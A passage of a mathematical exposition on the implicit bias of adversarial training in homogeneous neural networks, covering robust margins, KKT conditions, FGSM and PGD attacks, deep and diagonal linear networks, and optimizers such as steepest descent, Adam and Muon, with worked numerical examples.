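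The exact worst perturbation is scale-invariant because multiplying the parameters by $\alpha$ multiplies the output at every input in the ball by the same $\alpha^L$, so the same input or inputs still minimize $yf$. Tsilivis and colleagues verified this invariance directly for the network $\langle u_+^2-u_-^2,\,x\rangle$, where the squares are coordinatewise. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the worst perturbation of a positive example is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_+^2-u_-^2)$, and scaling $u_+$ and $u_-$ by a common factor does not change the sign.

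An attack that adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient is not scale-invariant. Network A, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, has output 2 at the input $(3,1)$. With label $+1$, its loss gradient there is about $(-0.135,\,0.135)$. Doubling all the parameters raises the output to 8 and changes the gradient to about $(-0.0013,\,0.0013)$. FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives the perturbation $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ in both cases, but the raw gradient step becomes a hundred times shorter. As the parameters grow during training, the raw gradient perturbations vanish and the network ends up training on the clean examples.

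The same thing can happen by accident. An implementation of FGM may add a small constant to $\|g\|_2$ in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the constant is $10^{-12}$ and network A's parameters have grown until its output at $(3,1)$ is 40, the gradient has length about $10^{-16}$, and the perturbation shrinks to about one ten-thousandth of its intended length. Training can produce even smaller losses than in this example. Lyu and Li brought the clean training loss of a convolutional network below $10^{-800}$.

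With three or more classes, even FGSM can depend on the scale. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss averages over the wrong classes, with weights that depend exponentially on their scores. Suppose that, relative to the score of the correct class, raising one input coordinate increases the score of class 2 at rate 1 and decreases the score of class 3 at rate 2. If the score of class 2 is one unit above that of class 3, the gradient in this coordinate is proportional to $e-2\approx0.72$, and FGSM raises the coordinate. If all scores are half as large, the gradient is proportional to $e^{0.5}-2\approx-0.35$, and FGSM lowers it. An attack on the difference between the correct score and the largest other score avoids this problem, because all the score differences scale together.

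### Exact worst-case training as ordinary training

For an attack that finds the exact worst perturbation, define the robust output margin of example $i$ as

$$m_i(\theta)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta).$$

Since the exponential loss decreases in the output margin, the largest loss in the ball occurs where the output margin is smallest. The adversarial loss is therefore

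$$\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta)=\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}e^{-y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta)}=\sum_i e^{-m_i(\theta)}.$$

The adversarial loss is the clean loss with each $q_i$ replaced by $m_i$. The proof by Lyu and Li uses only homogeneity, a bounded rate of change near each point, and a chain rule along the training path. It does not use the fact that $q_i$ comes from a single input, so the clean theorem applies directly to the $m_i$ if they have these three properties.

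Homogeneity holds because multiplying every quantity by $\alpha^L$ also multiplies their minimum by $\alpha^L$. In network A, the worst Euclidean perturbation of length 1 lowers the output at $(3,1)$ from 2 to about 0.59. With doubled parameters, the same perturbation lowers the output from 8 to about 2.34.

For the bounded rate of change, suppose that near some parameter vector the output at every input in the ball changes by at most $K$ per unit of parameter change. Standard ReLU networks have such a constant. Take two nearby parameter vectors $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and let $x'$ be the worst input for $\theta'$. Then

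$$m_i(\theta)\le y_i f(\theta;x')\le y_i f(\theta';x')+K\|\theta-\theta'\|=m_i(\theta')+K\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Exchanging the two vectors gives the same bound in the other direction, so $m_i$ changes by at most $K\|\theta-\theta'\|$.

The chain rule follows from definability, the condition that Ji and Telgarsky used to prove that the direction converges. If the output is definable as a function of the parameters and the input together, its minimum over an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ ball is also definable, because polynomial inequalities describe the ball and definable sets remain definable under projections and complements. Lyu and Li cite a result of Davis and colleagues showing that such functions satisfy a chain rule. Ji and Telgarsky's argument then applies to the $m_i$ as well, so the direction converges to a single limit.

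The clean proof now needs only a change of symbols. The smoothed margin becomes

$$\tilde\gamma_\varepsilon(\theta)=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

and it never decreases once the adversarial loss is below 1. Its distance from the robust margin is at most $\log n/\|\theta\|^L$. Although each ball contains infinitely many inputs, the bound depends only on the number of examples $n$, because each example contributes only its worst perturbation to the loss.

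The reduction also weakens two assumptions in the restated theorem. The theorem no longer has to assume scale invariance, since exact minimization guarantees it. It also no longer has to assume that the adversarial loss tends to zero. If the loss falls below 1 at some time, the monotonicity argument implies that it then tends to zero.

The dual-norm formula gives $m_i$ explicitly for a linear classifier, but for nonlinear models the reduction identifies the constrained problem without giving a formula for its constraints. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that even when the output is linear in a fixed list of nonlinear features, it is unclear how to compute the minimum over the ball without knowing more about the features.

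### The KKT conditions with several worst perturbations

The first KKT condition needs the gradient of $m_i$ with respect to the parameters. When example $i$ has only one worst perturbation and the network is smooth, this is simply the gradient of the output margin at the perturbed input. When several perturbations tie, $m_i$ usually has a kink, and its subgradients are the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs. The conditions for the robust-margin problem are therefore

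$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_k\mu_{ik}\,y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x_i+\delta_{ik}),\qquad \lambda_i\big(m_i(\theta)-1\big)=0,$$

together with $m_i(\theta)\ge1$. Each $\delta_{ik}$ is a worst perturbation of example $i$. The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative, and so are the weights $\mu_{ik}$, which add up to 1 for each example. For ReLU networks, the gradients at the tied inputs must include limits of gradients at nearby parameters and nearby inputs.

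The regularity condition on the constraints also still holds. The inner product of $\theta$ with any of these weighted averages is $L\,m_i(\theta)$, by Euler's identity at each perturbed input. Moving along $\theta$ therefore increases $m_i$ for every tight constraint, as in clean training.

A network with two trainable parameters shows why the weights are necessary. Let the input be a single number, and let

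$$f(a,b;x)=a^2\big(2+x-\tfrac12x^3\big)+b^2(2-x).$$

The network is homogeneous of order 2 in $(a,b)$. The only training example is $x=0$ with label $+1$, and the attacker may move it anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. When $b^2=\tfrac58a^2$, the lowest output on this interval is $3.125a^2$, and the network attains it at two separate inputs, $x=1$ and $x=-\tfrac12$. The parameter gradients there are $(5a,\,2b)$ and $(3.125a,\,5b)$. Neither is parallel to $(a,b)$, so neither perturbation can satisfy the first condition alone. But with weights $\tfrac5{13}$ and $\tfrac8{13}$, the average is

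$$\tfrac5{13}(5a,\,2b)+\tfrac8{13}(3.125a,\,5b)=\tfrac{50}{13}(a,b),$$

which is parallel to $(a,b)$, as the condition requires.

Gradient flow on the exact adversarial loss reaches this direction from any start where both $a$ and $b$ are nonzero. If $b^2$ is less than $\tfrac58a^2$, the worst input lies to the left of zero, where $b$ has the larger relative growth rate, and if $b^2$ is more than $\tfrac58a^2$, the worst input is $x=1$, where $a$ does. Once $b^2/a^2$ reaches $\tfrac58$, both parameters grow in fixed proportion. With small finite steps, training alternates between the two perturbations, and the weights $\mu_{ik}$ give the average contribution of each. The normalized robust margin in this direction is $\tfrac{25}{13}\approx1.92$, the largest of any direction for this network.

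### Why exact attacks allow the gradient to ignore the attack

In practice, adversarial training computes a perturbation, treats the perturbed input as a constant rather than differentiating through the attack, and updates the parameters with the gradient of the loss at that input. Li, Fang and colleagues analyze this procedure for linear classifiers, using the exact worst perturbation at each step, in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. Because the perturbation depends on the parameters, it is not obvious that the resulting direction is a gradient of the adversarial loss.

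For exact maximization it is, by an envelope argument known as Danskin's theorem. Let $x^*$ be a worst input for example $i$ at the current parameters $\theta$, and compare two functions of a nearby parameter vector $\theta'$. The first is the robust output margin $m_i(\theta')$, for which the attacker may choose a new input. The second is $y_i f(\theta';x^*)$, for which the input stays at $x^*$. The first can never exceed the second, and the two are equal at $\theta'=\theta$. Their difference therefore has a maximum at $\theta$, and if both functions are differentiable there, its gradient must be zero. So

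$$\nabla m_i(\theta)=y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x^*).$$

The same comparison works along the training path. At almost every time, the margin $m_i$ changes at the same rate as the output margin at the fixed input $x^*$. The adversarial loss therefore falls at the rate $\|\dot\theta\|^2$, just as the clean loss does. The proof that the smoothed margin is monotone depends on this step.

### What FGSM, FGM and PGD require

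For a general attack, write $\delta_i(\theta)$ for its perturbation of example $i$, and let $r_i(\theta)=y_i f(\theta;x_i+\delta_i(\theta))$ be the output margin at the attacked input. The parameters move with velocity

$$\dot\theta=\sum_i e^{-r_i}v_i,\qquad v_i=y_i\nabla_\theta f(\theta;x)\ \text{ at } x=x_i+\delta_i(\theta).$$

Part of the clean proof holds for any attack. Euler's identity holds at every fixed input, so $\langle v_i,\theta\rangle=L\,r_i$. The formula for the growth of the norm is therefore the same, with $r_i$ in place of $q_i$.

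The difficulty lies in the rate at which the loss falls. While the perturbations change smoothly, the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\|\dot\theta\|^2+\sum_i e^{-r_i}\,y_i\big\langle\nabla_x f(\theta;x_i+\delta_i),\,\dot\delta_i\big\rangle.$$

The sum comes from the motion of the perturbations, which the parameter update does not account for. If the sum is negative, the loss falls more slowly than the proof requires and may even rise.

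Scale invariance makes this sum zero when only the norm of the parameters grows, because the perturbations then do not change. It doesn't control the sum while the direction of the parameters is still changing. Scale invariance also ensures that the perturbed inputs depend only on the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$. This matters because the KKT conditions concern a copy of the parameters rescaled so that the smallest output margin is one, and the attack on this copy must produce the same inputs as the attack during training.

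The sum is also zero if each perturbation is a local optimum of the attack and moves continuously. Under a Euclidean limit, the gradient $\nabla_x f$ is zero if the locally worst input lies inside the ball. If the input stays on the surface, it moves along the surface while the gradient is perpendicular to it, so their inner product is zero. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, each coordinate contributes zero because it either has zero gradient or stays fixed at its limit. The loss therefore falls at the required rate if PGD converges to a locally worst perturbation and follows it without jumping to another, even if that perturbation is not the global worst case. The constraint in the limiting problem then applies at that local optimum.

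One-step attacks satisfy this condition when the whole ball around an example lies in a single region where the ReLU network's output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. FGSM and FGM then return the exact worst perturbation for their respective norms. If the ball crosses into other regions, the gradient at the clean example may point away from the worst input.

Each coordinate of an FGSM perturbation can only be $-\varepsilon$, $0$ or $\varepsilon$, so there are finitely many possible perturbations. The same is true of PGD with sign steps, a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps. If the perturbations stop changing during training, the rest of the run is ordinary training on a fixed set of perturbed examples. The clean theorem then applies unchanged, provided that the loss on these examples falls below 1. For FGSM, the perturbations stop changing if the parameter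 direction converges to one at which the input gradients are continuous and have no zero coordinates.

### An example in which FGSM misses the KKT point

The two-parameter network above shows what can go wrong when an attack jumps. The slope of its output at the clean input $x=0$ is $a^2-b^2$. FGSM with $\varepsilon=1$ therefore moves the input to $-1$ when $a>b>0$, and to $1$ when $b>a>0$.

Suppose training starts at $(a,b)=(1,\tfrac12)$. At $x=-1$, the parameter gradient is $(3a,\,6b)$, so $b$ grows at twice the relative rate of $a$, and the path reaches $(2,2)$. Just before this point, the output at the attacked input is close to 18. Just after it, FGSM switches to $x=1$, where the output is only 14. The adversarial loss jumps from about $e^{-18}$ to about $e^{-14}$, a factor of about 55, although the parameters have barely moved.

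At $x=1$, the parameter gradient is $(5a,\,2b)$, so $a$ now grows faster and the path moves back toward the line $a=b$. The updates push toward this line from both sides, so small gradient steps zigzag along it while both parameters grow without limit. The adversarial loss still tends to zero, and the parameter direction converges to that of $(1,1)$.

This direction is not a KKT point of the robust-margin problem. When $a=b$, the output is $a^2(4-\tfrac12x^3)$, so the only worst input is $x=1$, and the gradient there, $(5a,\,2b)$, is not parallel to $(a,b)$. The zigzag satisfies the first KKT condition on average, because the gradients at $-1$ and $1$ contribute equally and their average is $(4a,\,4b)$. But it fails the second condition, which requires the input $-1$ to have multiplier zero because the output there, $4.5a^2$, is above the $3.5a^2$ at $1$.

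The same network and starting point give three different limits, depending on which inputs the network trains on:

| Training input | Limit of $b^2/a^2$ | Robust margin, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean example | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| FGSM perturbation | 1 | 1.75 |
| Exact worst perturbation | 0.625 | 1.92 |

Clean training keeps the ratio at its initial value, because at $x=0$ both parameters grow at the same relative rate. FGSM improves the robust margin only slightly. A PGD attack with small steps that starts at the clean example can fail in the same way as FGSM. When $b^2/a^2$ is between $0.625$ and $1$, the slope at zero moves the attack left, toward a local minimum of the output, but the worst input is at $x=1$. Random starting points spread over the whole interval would let some runs reach the worst input.

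The network in this example is a polynomial, FGSM is scale-invariant, and the adversarial loss goes to zero. The clean proof fails only because the attacked output margin $r_i$ jumps as the direction crosses $a=b$. Extending the proof to FGSM, FGM or PGD therefore requires assuming that the attacked margins are regular along the training path, at least from some time onward, and not just that the network is locally Lipschitz.

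### Finite steps and other optimizers

The reduction only replaces one set of margin functions with another, so clean-training results for other optimizers can also carry over to adversarial training. Tsilivis and colleagues expected a similar margin result for adversarial training with steepest descent, a family of methods that measure step length in a chosen norm. They did not yet have such a theorem even for clean training of homogeneous networks, and they described the extension to adversarial training as a leap of faith. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich et al., 2024) later proved the clean theorem for infinitely small steps. The result also covers exact adversarial training, as long as the robust output margins meet its regularity conditions.

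Results that require smooth networks do not carry over in this way, because taking the minimum over a ball can create kinks. The polynomial network above is smooth, but its robust output margin has a kink at $b^2=\tfrac58a^2$, the direction training converges to. This rules out direct use of Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent with finite steps, which requires outputs that are twice differentiable in the parameters. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* also assumes smoothness. Schechtman and Schreuder's theorem for constant step sizes allows kinks and is therefore a better starting point, though it would then have to assume that the robust margin is positive.

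Direct proofs for finite step sizes exist for linear classifiers. Each robust output margin of a linear classifier is a concave function of the weights, so the only KKT point is the classifier with the largest robust margin. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training with gradient descent converges in direction to this classifier, but their result requires an exponentially small step size. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that, for logistic regression, training converges to a robust maximum-margin direction with any constant step size.

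## How do the architecture and the optimizer change the classifier that is selected?

The robust-margin problem minimizes the norm of the parameters, and the norm needed to represent a given classifier may depend on the architecture. Training may therefore select different classifiers for networks that can compute the same functions. This is clearest in linear networks, where the classifier is a single weight vector $w$ and the worst perturbation has a formula. The optimizer also matters because it determines which norm is minimized, and that norm is Euclidean only for gradient descent.

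### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them:

$$f(\theta;x)=W_L\cdots W_2W_1x=\langle w,x\rangle.$$

A deep linear network with $L$ layers can compute only linear functions of the input, but it is homogeneous of order $L$ in its parameters. For clean training on linearly separable data, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix. Adjacent layers also align, so that each layer's output lies mostly along one direction and the next layer responds to that direction. With the logistic loss, the product $w$ of the weight matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier.

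Lv and Zhu proved that when a deep linear network is adversarially trained with gradient descent, the product of its weight matrices also converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution of the unperturbed dataset.

An $\ell_2$ attack does not change the final direction if it is weak enough that the largest margin remains positive. By the dual-norm formula, the worst perturbation lowers every output margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so it lowers every margin normalized by $\|w\|_2$ by $\varepsilon$. This reduction is the same for every example and every direction $w$, so the direction with the largest margin stays the same.

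An $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers the normalized margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ instead. The ratio of norms is 1 if $w$ has a single nonzero coordinate and $\sqrt d$ if all $d$ coordinates have the same size. The reduction in margin depends on the direction of $w$ and is smaller for sparse classifiers. The best direction can change, so Lv and Zhu's conclusion about the original dataset doesn't hold for $\ell_\infty$ attacks in general.

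The KKT conditions show what a deep linear network converges to under either attack. Write $m_i(w)=y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ for the robust output margin, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the attack's norm. Let the vector $a$ be the transpose of $W_L\cdots W_2$, so that $w=W_1^\top a$. For the first layer, the first KKT condition of the robust-margin problem is

$$W_1=a\,g^\top,\qquad g=\sum_i\lambda_i s_i,$$

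where $s_i$ is a subgradient of $m_i$ at $w$. Substituting this into $w=W_1^\top a$ gives $w=\|a\|^2g$. That is the first KKT condition of a much simpler problem:

$$\min_w\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i(w)\ge1\;\text{ for all } i.$$

The multipliers are $\|a\|^2\lambda_i$, and the second condition is unchanged. Since each $m_i$ is concave, the simpler problem has a single KKT point, its global minimum. By the convergence theorem for exact worst-case training, gradient flow therefore selects the same classifier at every depth if the adversarial loss ever falls below 1.

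Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the preprint of their paper on linear classifiers, found this minimum for networks with one layer. They also rewrote the problem so that the attack appears in the objective:

$$\min_w\;\|w\|_2+\eta\,\|w\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\;\text{ for all } i,$$

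where $\eta>0$ depends on $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training thus acts like clean training with an extra penalty on the dual norm. For an $\ell_2$ attack, the two norms are the same and the penalty has no effect on the direction. The small dataset in their experiments happens to have the same solution, $(0,1)$, for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but this is a coincidence of that dataset.

### Diagonal linear networks

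A diagonal linear network also computes a linear function, but it builds each coordinate of $w$ from its own two parameters:

$$f(u;x)=\langle u_+^2-u_-^2,\,x\rangle,$$

with the squares taken coordinatewise. The two-parameter network $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$ from the earlier sections is the positive half of such a network. Tsilivis and colleagues applied Lv and Zhu's theorem to this architecture. If the adversarial loss tends to zero, gradient flow converges in direction to a KKT point of the robust-margin problem, which minimizes $\tfrac12(\|u_+\|_2^2+\|u_-\|_2^2)$.

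To see what this means for the classifier, fix one coordinate $w_k$ and look for the cheapest parameters that produce it. The two squares must differ by $w_k$, so their sum is at least $|w_k|$, and it equals $|w_k|$ when one of them is zero. Adding up the coordinates gives

$$\min_{u_+^2-u_-^2=w}\big(\|u_+\|_2^2+\|u_-\|_2^2\big)=\|w\|_1.$$

A small $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters is therefore a small $\ell_1$ norm of the classifier. At its minimum, the robust-margin problem for a diagonal network solves

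$$\min_w\|w\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i(w)\ge1\;\text{ for all } i.$$

In a fully connected linear network of depth $L$, the minimum squared norm of the parameters that produce $w$ is $L\|w\|_2^{2/L}$. This increases with $\|w\|_2$ at every depth, so adding layers doesn't change which classifier has the smallest parameter norm. In a diagonal network that builds each coordinate as a product of $D$ parameters, the minimum squared norm is $D\sum_k|w_k|^{2/D}$, which favours sparse classifiers more strongly as $D$ grows. Kunin and colleagues describe an earlier result by Gunasekar and colleagues that derives the matching margin for clean training.

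A dataset with two examples makes the difference concrete. Put $(2,1)$ in the positive class and $(-2,-1)$ in the negative class, and let the attacker change each coordinate by up to $0.5$. Both examples give the same constraint, and for nonnegative weights it is

$$2w_1+w_2-0.5(w_1+w_2)=1.5w_1+0.5w_2\ge1.$$

Of the vectors $w$ that satisfy it, $w=(0.6,0.2)$ has the smallest $\ell_2$ norm and $w=(\tfrac23,0)$ has the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Each of the last two columns of the table gives the distance from each example to the decision boundary in one norm, which is the robust radius against an attacker who uses that norm.

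| Training | Direction of $w$ | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, clean | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Fully connected, $\ell_\infty$ attack, ε = 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| Diagonal, clean or with the same attack | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three classifiers withstand the training attack easily. The diagonal network's architecture already favours a small $\ell_1$ norm, so its classifier has the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ distance even though the attack had no influence on its direction. For $\varepsilon<1$, the fully connected network's direction moves only part of the way towards the diagonal network's, to $(2-\varepsilon,\,1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon\ge 1$, the two networks have the same direction.

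Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, the diagonal network's bias toward sparse classifiers is a disadvantage. With $\ell_2$ perturbations of radius 1 or less, it still selects $(1,0)$, while the fully connected network selects $(2,1)$, the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ distance. At the larger radius $\varepsilon=2$, however, the diagonal network's minimum has direction $(0.69,0.31)$, close to $(2,1)$. Tsilivis and colleagues call the harm from a mismatch between the implicit bias and the attack the "price of implicit bias". They measure it on new inputs, where it also depends on how sparse the data are.

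### Why a KKT point is weaker for diagonal networks

Tsilivis and colleagues point out that their result for diagonal networks proves convergence only to a KKT point, and not to the minimum of the $\ell_1$ problem. For a fully connected linear network, the two are the same by the argument above. For a diagonal network, the first KKT condition is

$$u_{+,k}=2g_k\,u_{+,k},\qquad u_{-,k}=-2g_k\,u_{-,k},$$

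with $g$ again the weighted sum of subgradients. If $w_k$ is positive, then $u_{+,k}$ is nonzero and $2g_k$ must be 1. If $w_k$ is negative, $2g_k$ must be $-1$. The optimality conditions of the $\ell_1$ problem require the same, but they also require $|2g_k|\le1$ wherever $w_k=0$. The KKT conditions of the network impose nothing on such a coordinate if both of its parameters are zero.

In the example with the $\ell_\infty$ attack, this gap allows a second KKT point, at $w=(0,2)$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is three times the minimum, and its decision boundary is at $\ell_\infty$ distance 1 from the examples instead of 2. It is not a local minimum, because raising $w_1$ slightly above zero allows $w_2$ to fall by three times as much. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* proves that such points can occur in clean training of two-layer diagonal networks.

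As in clean training of the two-parameter network, gradient flow reaches the inferior point only from special starts, such as one where both parameters of the first coordinate are exactly zero. A coordinate with $|2g_k|>1$ generally grows faster, relative to its size, than the coordinates in the limiting solution, so it seems unlikely to stay negligible if its parameters start away from zero. Tsilivis and colleagues believe one can prove global optimality by extending Moroshko and colleagues' analysis of clean training, but they do not prove it.

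### Steepest descent

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same with length measured in another norm. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,\Delta_t,\qquad \Delta_t\in\arg\min_{\|u\|\le\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*}\langle u,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\rangle,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is now the dual of the optimizer's norm and $\eta_t$ is the step size. Suppose the gradient is $(3,-4)$. Ignoring the length of the step, the $\ell_2$ norm gives the direction $(-0.6,0.8)$, which is gradient descent. The $\ell_1$ norm gives $(0,1)$. This is coordinate descent, which changes only the parameter with the largest gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ norm gives $(-1,1)$, or sign gradient descent. It treats the parameters in the way that FGSM treats the input, except that it lowers the loss.

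For linear classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues proved an adversarial theorem that covers every $\ell_r$ norm with $r\ge1$. With infinitely small steps on the exact worst-case exponential loss, steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm attains the largest possible value of

$$\min_i\frac{m_i(w)}{\|w\|_r}$$

in the limit. It therefore selects a classifier with the smallest $\ell_r$ norm among those that classify every perturbed example with margin one. The theorem applies to any attack with an $\ell_p$ limit, as long as some linear classifier separates the perturbed data.

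The proof uses an inequality between the gradient and the best margin. Let $\gamma>0$ be the largest robust margin in the optimizer's norm $\|\cdot\|$, attained at a vector $\hat w$ of norm one. Each $m_i$ is concave and homogeneous of order one, so any subgradient $s_i$, at any $w$, satisfies $\langle s_i,\hat w\rangle\ge m_i(\hat w)\ge\gamma$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon\|_*\ge\langle-\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon,\hat w\rangle=\sum_ie^{-m_i(w)}\langle s_i,\hat w\rangle\ge\gamma\,\mathcal L_\varepsilon.$$

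Under the flow, the adversarial loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon\|_*^2$, and $\|w\|$ grows at a rate of at most $\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon\|_*$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac1{\mathcal L_\varepsilon}=\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon\|_*^2}{\mathcal L_\varepsilon}\ge\gamma\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_\varepsilon\|_*\ge\gamma\,\frac{d\|w\|}{dt}.$$

Each unit increase in $\|w\|$ raises $\log(1/\mathcal L_\varepsilon)$ by at least $\gamma$. The smallest robust output margin is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L_\varepsilon)$, so its ratio to $\|w\|$ must approach $\gamma$ as $\|w\|$ grows.

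In the two-example dataset with the $\ell_\infty$ attack, coordinate descent on a plain linear classifier selects $(1,0)$, the same direction as gradient descent on the diagonal network. Sign gradient descent selects $(1,1)$. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1.5 is the smallest of any classifier considered so far for this data, except the inferior KKT point. The choice of optimizer matters less as the attack gets stronger. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that all these norms select the same classifier at the largest radius for which the data remain separable. That radius is 2 in the example, but the three optimizers agree for every radius above 1.

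*Flavors of Margin*, also by Tsilivis and colleagues, proves a version of Lyu and Li's theorem for clean training of deep networks, with the optimizer's norm in place of the Euclidean one. Under the same assumptions on the network and the loss, every limit point of the parameter direction is the direction of a KKT point of the standard margin problem, with $\|\theta\|$ measured in the optimizer's norm. The proof follows Lyu and Li's but replaces Cauchy–Schwarz with the inequality $\langle\theta,-\nabla\mathcal L\rangle\le\|\theta\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal L\|_*$. The smoothed margin in the optimizer's norm never decreases, but margins in other norms may decrease. The theorem does not establish that the direction converges.

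*Flavors of Margin* covers only clean data, but its theorem also applies to exact adversarial training, where it gives KKT points of the robust-margin problem in the optimizer's norm.

The architecture and the optimizer together determine the quantity that the selected classifier minimizes, subject to the robust constraints. For a diagonal network, the smallest parameters that produce $w_k$ have size $|w_k|^{1/2}$, and the optimizer's norm determines how these sizes combine. The table shows the resulting quantity.

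| Optimizer | Plain linear classifier | Diagonal network |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | $\Vert w\Vert_1$ | $\sum_k \vert w_k\vert^{1/2}$ |
| Gradient descent | $\Vert w\Vert_2$ | $\Vert w\Vert_1$ |
| Sign gradient descent | $\Vert w\Vert_\infty$ | $\Vert w\Vert_\infty$ |

The theory proves that training reaches the minimum for the plain linear classifier, but for the diagonal network it guarantees only a KKT point of the corresponding problem in the parameters.

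### Muon and Adam

Practitioners mostly train large networks with Adam, and more recently also with Muon. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix. If the singular value decomposition of this average is $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon moves the weights along $-UV^\top$, so every singular direction changes by the same amount. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value), applied to the averaged gradient.

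*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that such averaging does not change the limiting problem if the learning rate falls faster than $t^{1/L-1}$ but its sum over time is infinite. The theorem also requires that the network is continuously differentiable in its parameters and that the parameter direction converges to one with a positive margin. For Muon, the norm in the limiting problem is the largest spectral norm of any layer.

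In a deep linear network, Muon's norm leads to the same best classifier as gradient descent. The Euclidean norm of $w$ is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, so at least one layer has spectral norm $\|w\|_2^{1/L}$ or more. Rank-one layers can all have exactly this norm, so the classifier that minimizes Muon's norm is again the one with the smallest $\|w\|_2$. In a nonlinear network, the two norms can lead to different functions.

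Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and moves the parameter by the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly compared with the averages, this ratio is close to $1$ or $-1$, and Adam behaves like sign gradient descent. The same paper proves that Adam then leads to a KKT point of the margin problem with the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the parameters. The proof makes similar assumptions and omits the small constant that implementations add to the denominator for numerical stability.

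The experiments in that paper trained two-layer networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest $\ell_2$ margin, and Muon reached the largest margin in its spectral norm. Adam and Signum, a version of sign gradient descent that uses an averaged gradient, reached the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover.

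Later in the year, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, showed that Adam's bias depends on the learning rate schedule. They considered learning rates proportional to $t^\alpha$ and found three regimes:

- For $\alpha<\frac1L-1$, Adam favours a large $\ell_\infty$ margin, as in the earlier theorem.
- For $\frac1L-1\le\alpha\le\frac1L-\frac12$, it still does so if the gradient converges in direction to a vector without zero coordinates. Whether this condition is necessary is open.
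- For $\alpha>\frac1L-\frac12$, no single norm describes its bias. This range includes a constant learning rate for any network of order 3 or higher.

For a three-layer network, the boundaries are at about $-0.67$ and $-0.17$.

The change comes from the average of the squared gradients. This average forgets old gradients at a fixed exponential rate. If the learning rate is high enough, the gradients shrink so quickly that the early ones continue to dominate the average. The relative step sizes of the parameters then approach fixed values that depend on the early gradients. From that point on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed scale for each parameter, and it leads to KKT points of

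$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\sum_j\sqrt{\omega_j}\,\theta_j^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta;x_i)\ge1\;\text{ for all } i,$$

where $\omega_j$ measures how large the gradients of parameter $j$ were, with early gradients counting heavily. (Parameters with $\omega_j=0$ receive an arbitrary positive weight.) The weights can differ between two runs on the same data. To see how much they can matter, take the two-example dataset with the $\ell_\infty$ attack and minimize a weighted $\ell_2$ norm of $w$. If the weight on $w_1^2$ is three times that on $w_2^2$, the best direction changes from $(3,1)$ to $(1,1)$.

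Gronich and Vardi also proved that no fixed function can replace the norm in this regime. For deep linear networks with one neuron per layer, only a constant function has KKT points that describe every run. For wider linear networks, the only convex functions with this property are constant, which rules out every squared norm.

The stability constant eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and Adam should then move toward a large $\ell_2$ margin, as gradient descent does. In experiments with the usual constant of $10^{-8}$, however, the $\ell_\infty$ margins of the different schedules still differed clearly when training ended.

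Neither paper proves an adversarial version. The theorem for Muon and the first regime of Adam requires smoothness, but robust output margins may not be smooth. The weighted $\ell_2$ result allows kinks, so it extends to exact adversarial training if the adversarial loss tends to zero and the robust margin stays above some positive number.

### Networks whose parameters scale at different rates

Biases, residual connections and normalization layers break homogeneity, but networks that use them are often still quasi-homogeneous. Kunin and colleagues define this to mean that each parameter $\theta_j$ has a rate $\lambda_j\ge0$ such that multiplying every $\theta_j$ by $e^{\alpha\lambda_j}$ multiplies the output by $e^\alpha$. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the output bias has rate 1 and all other parameters have rate $\tfrac12$.

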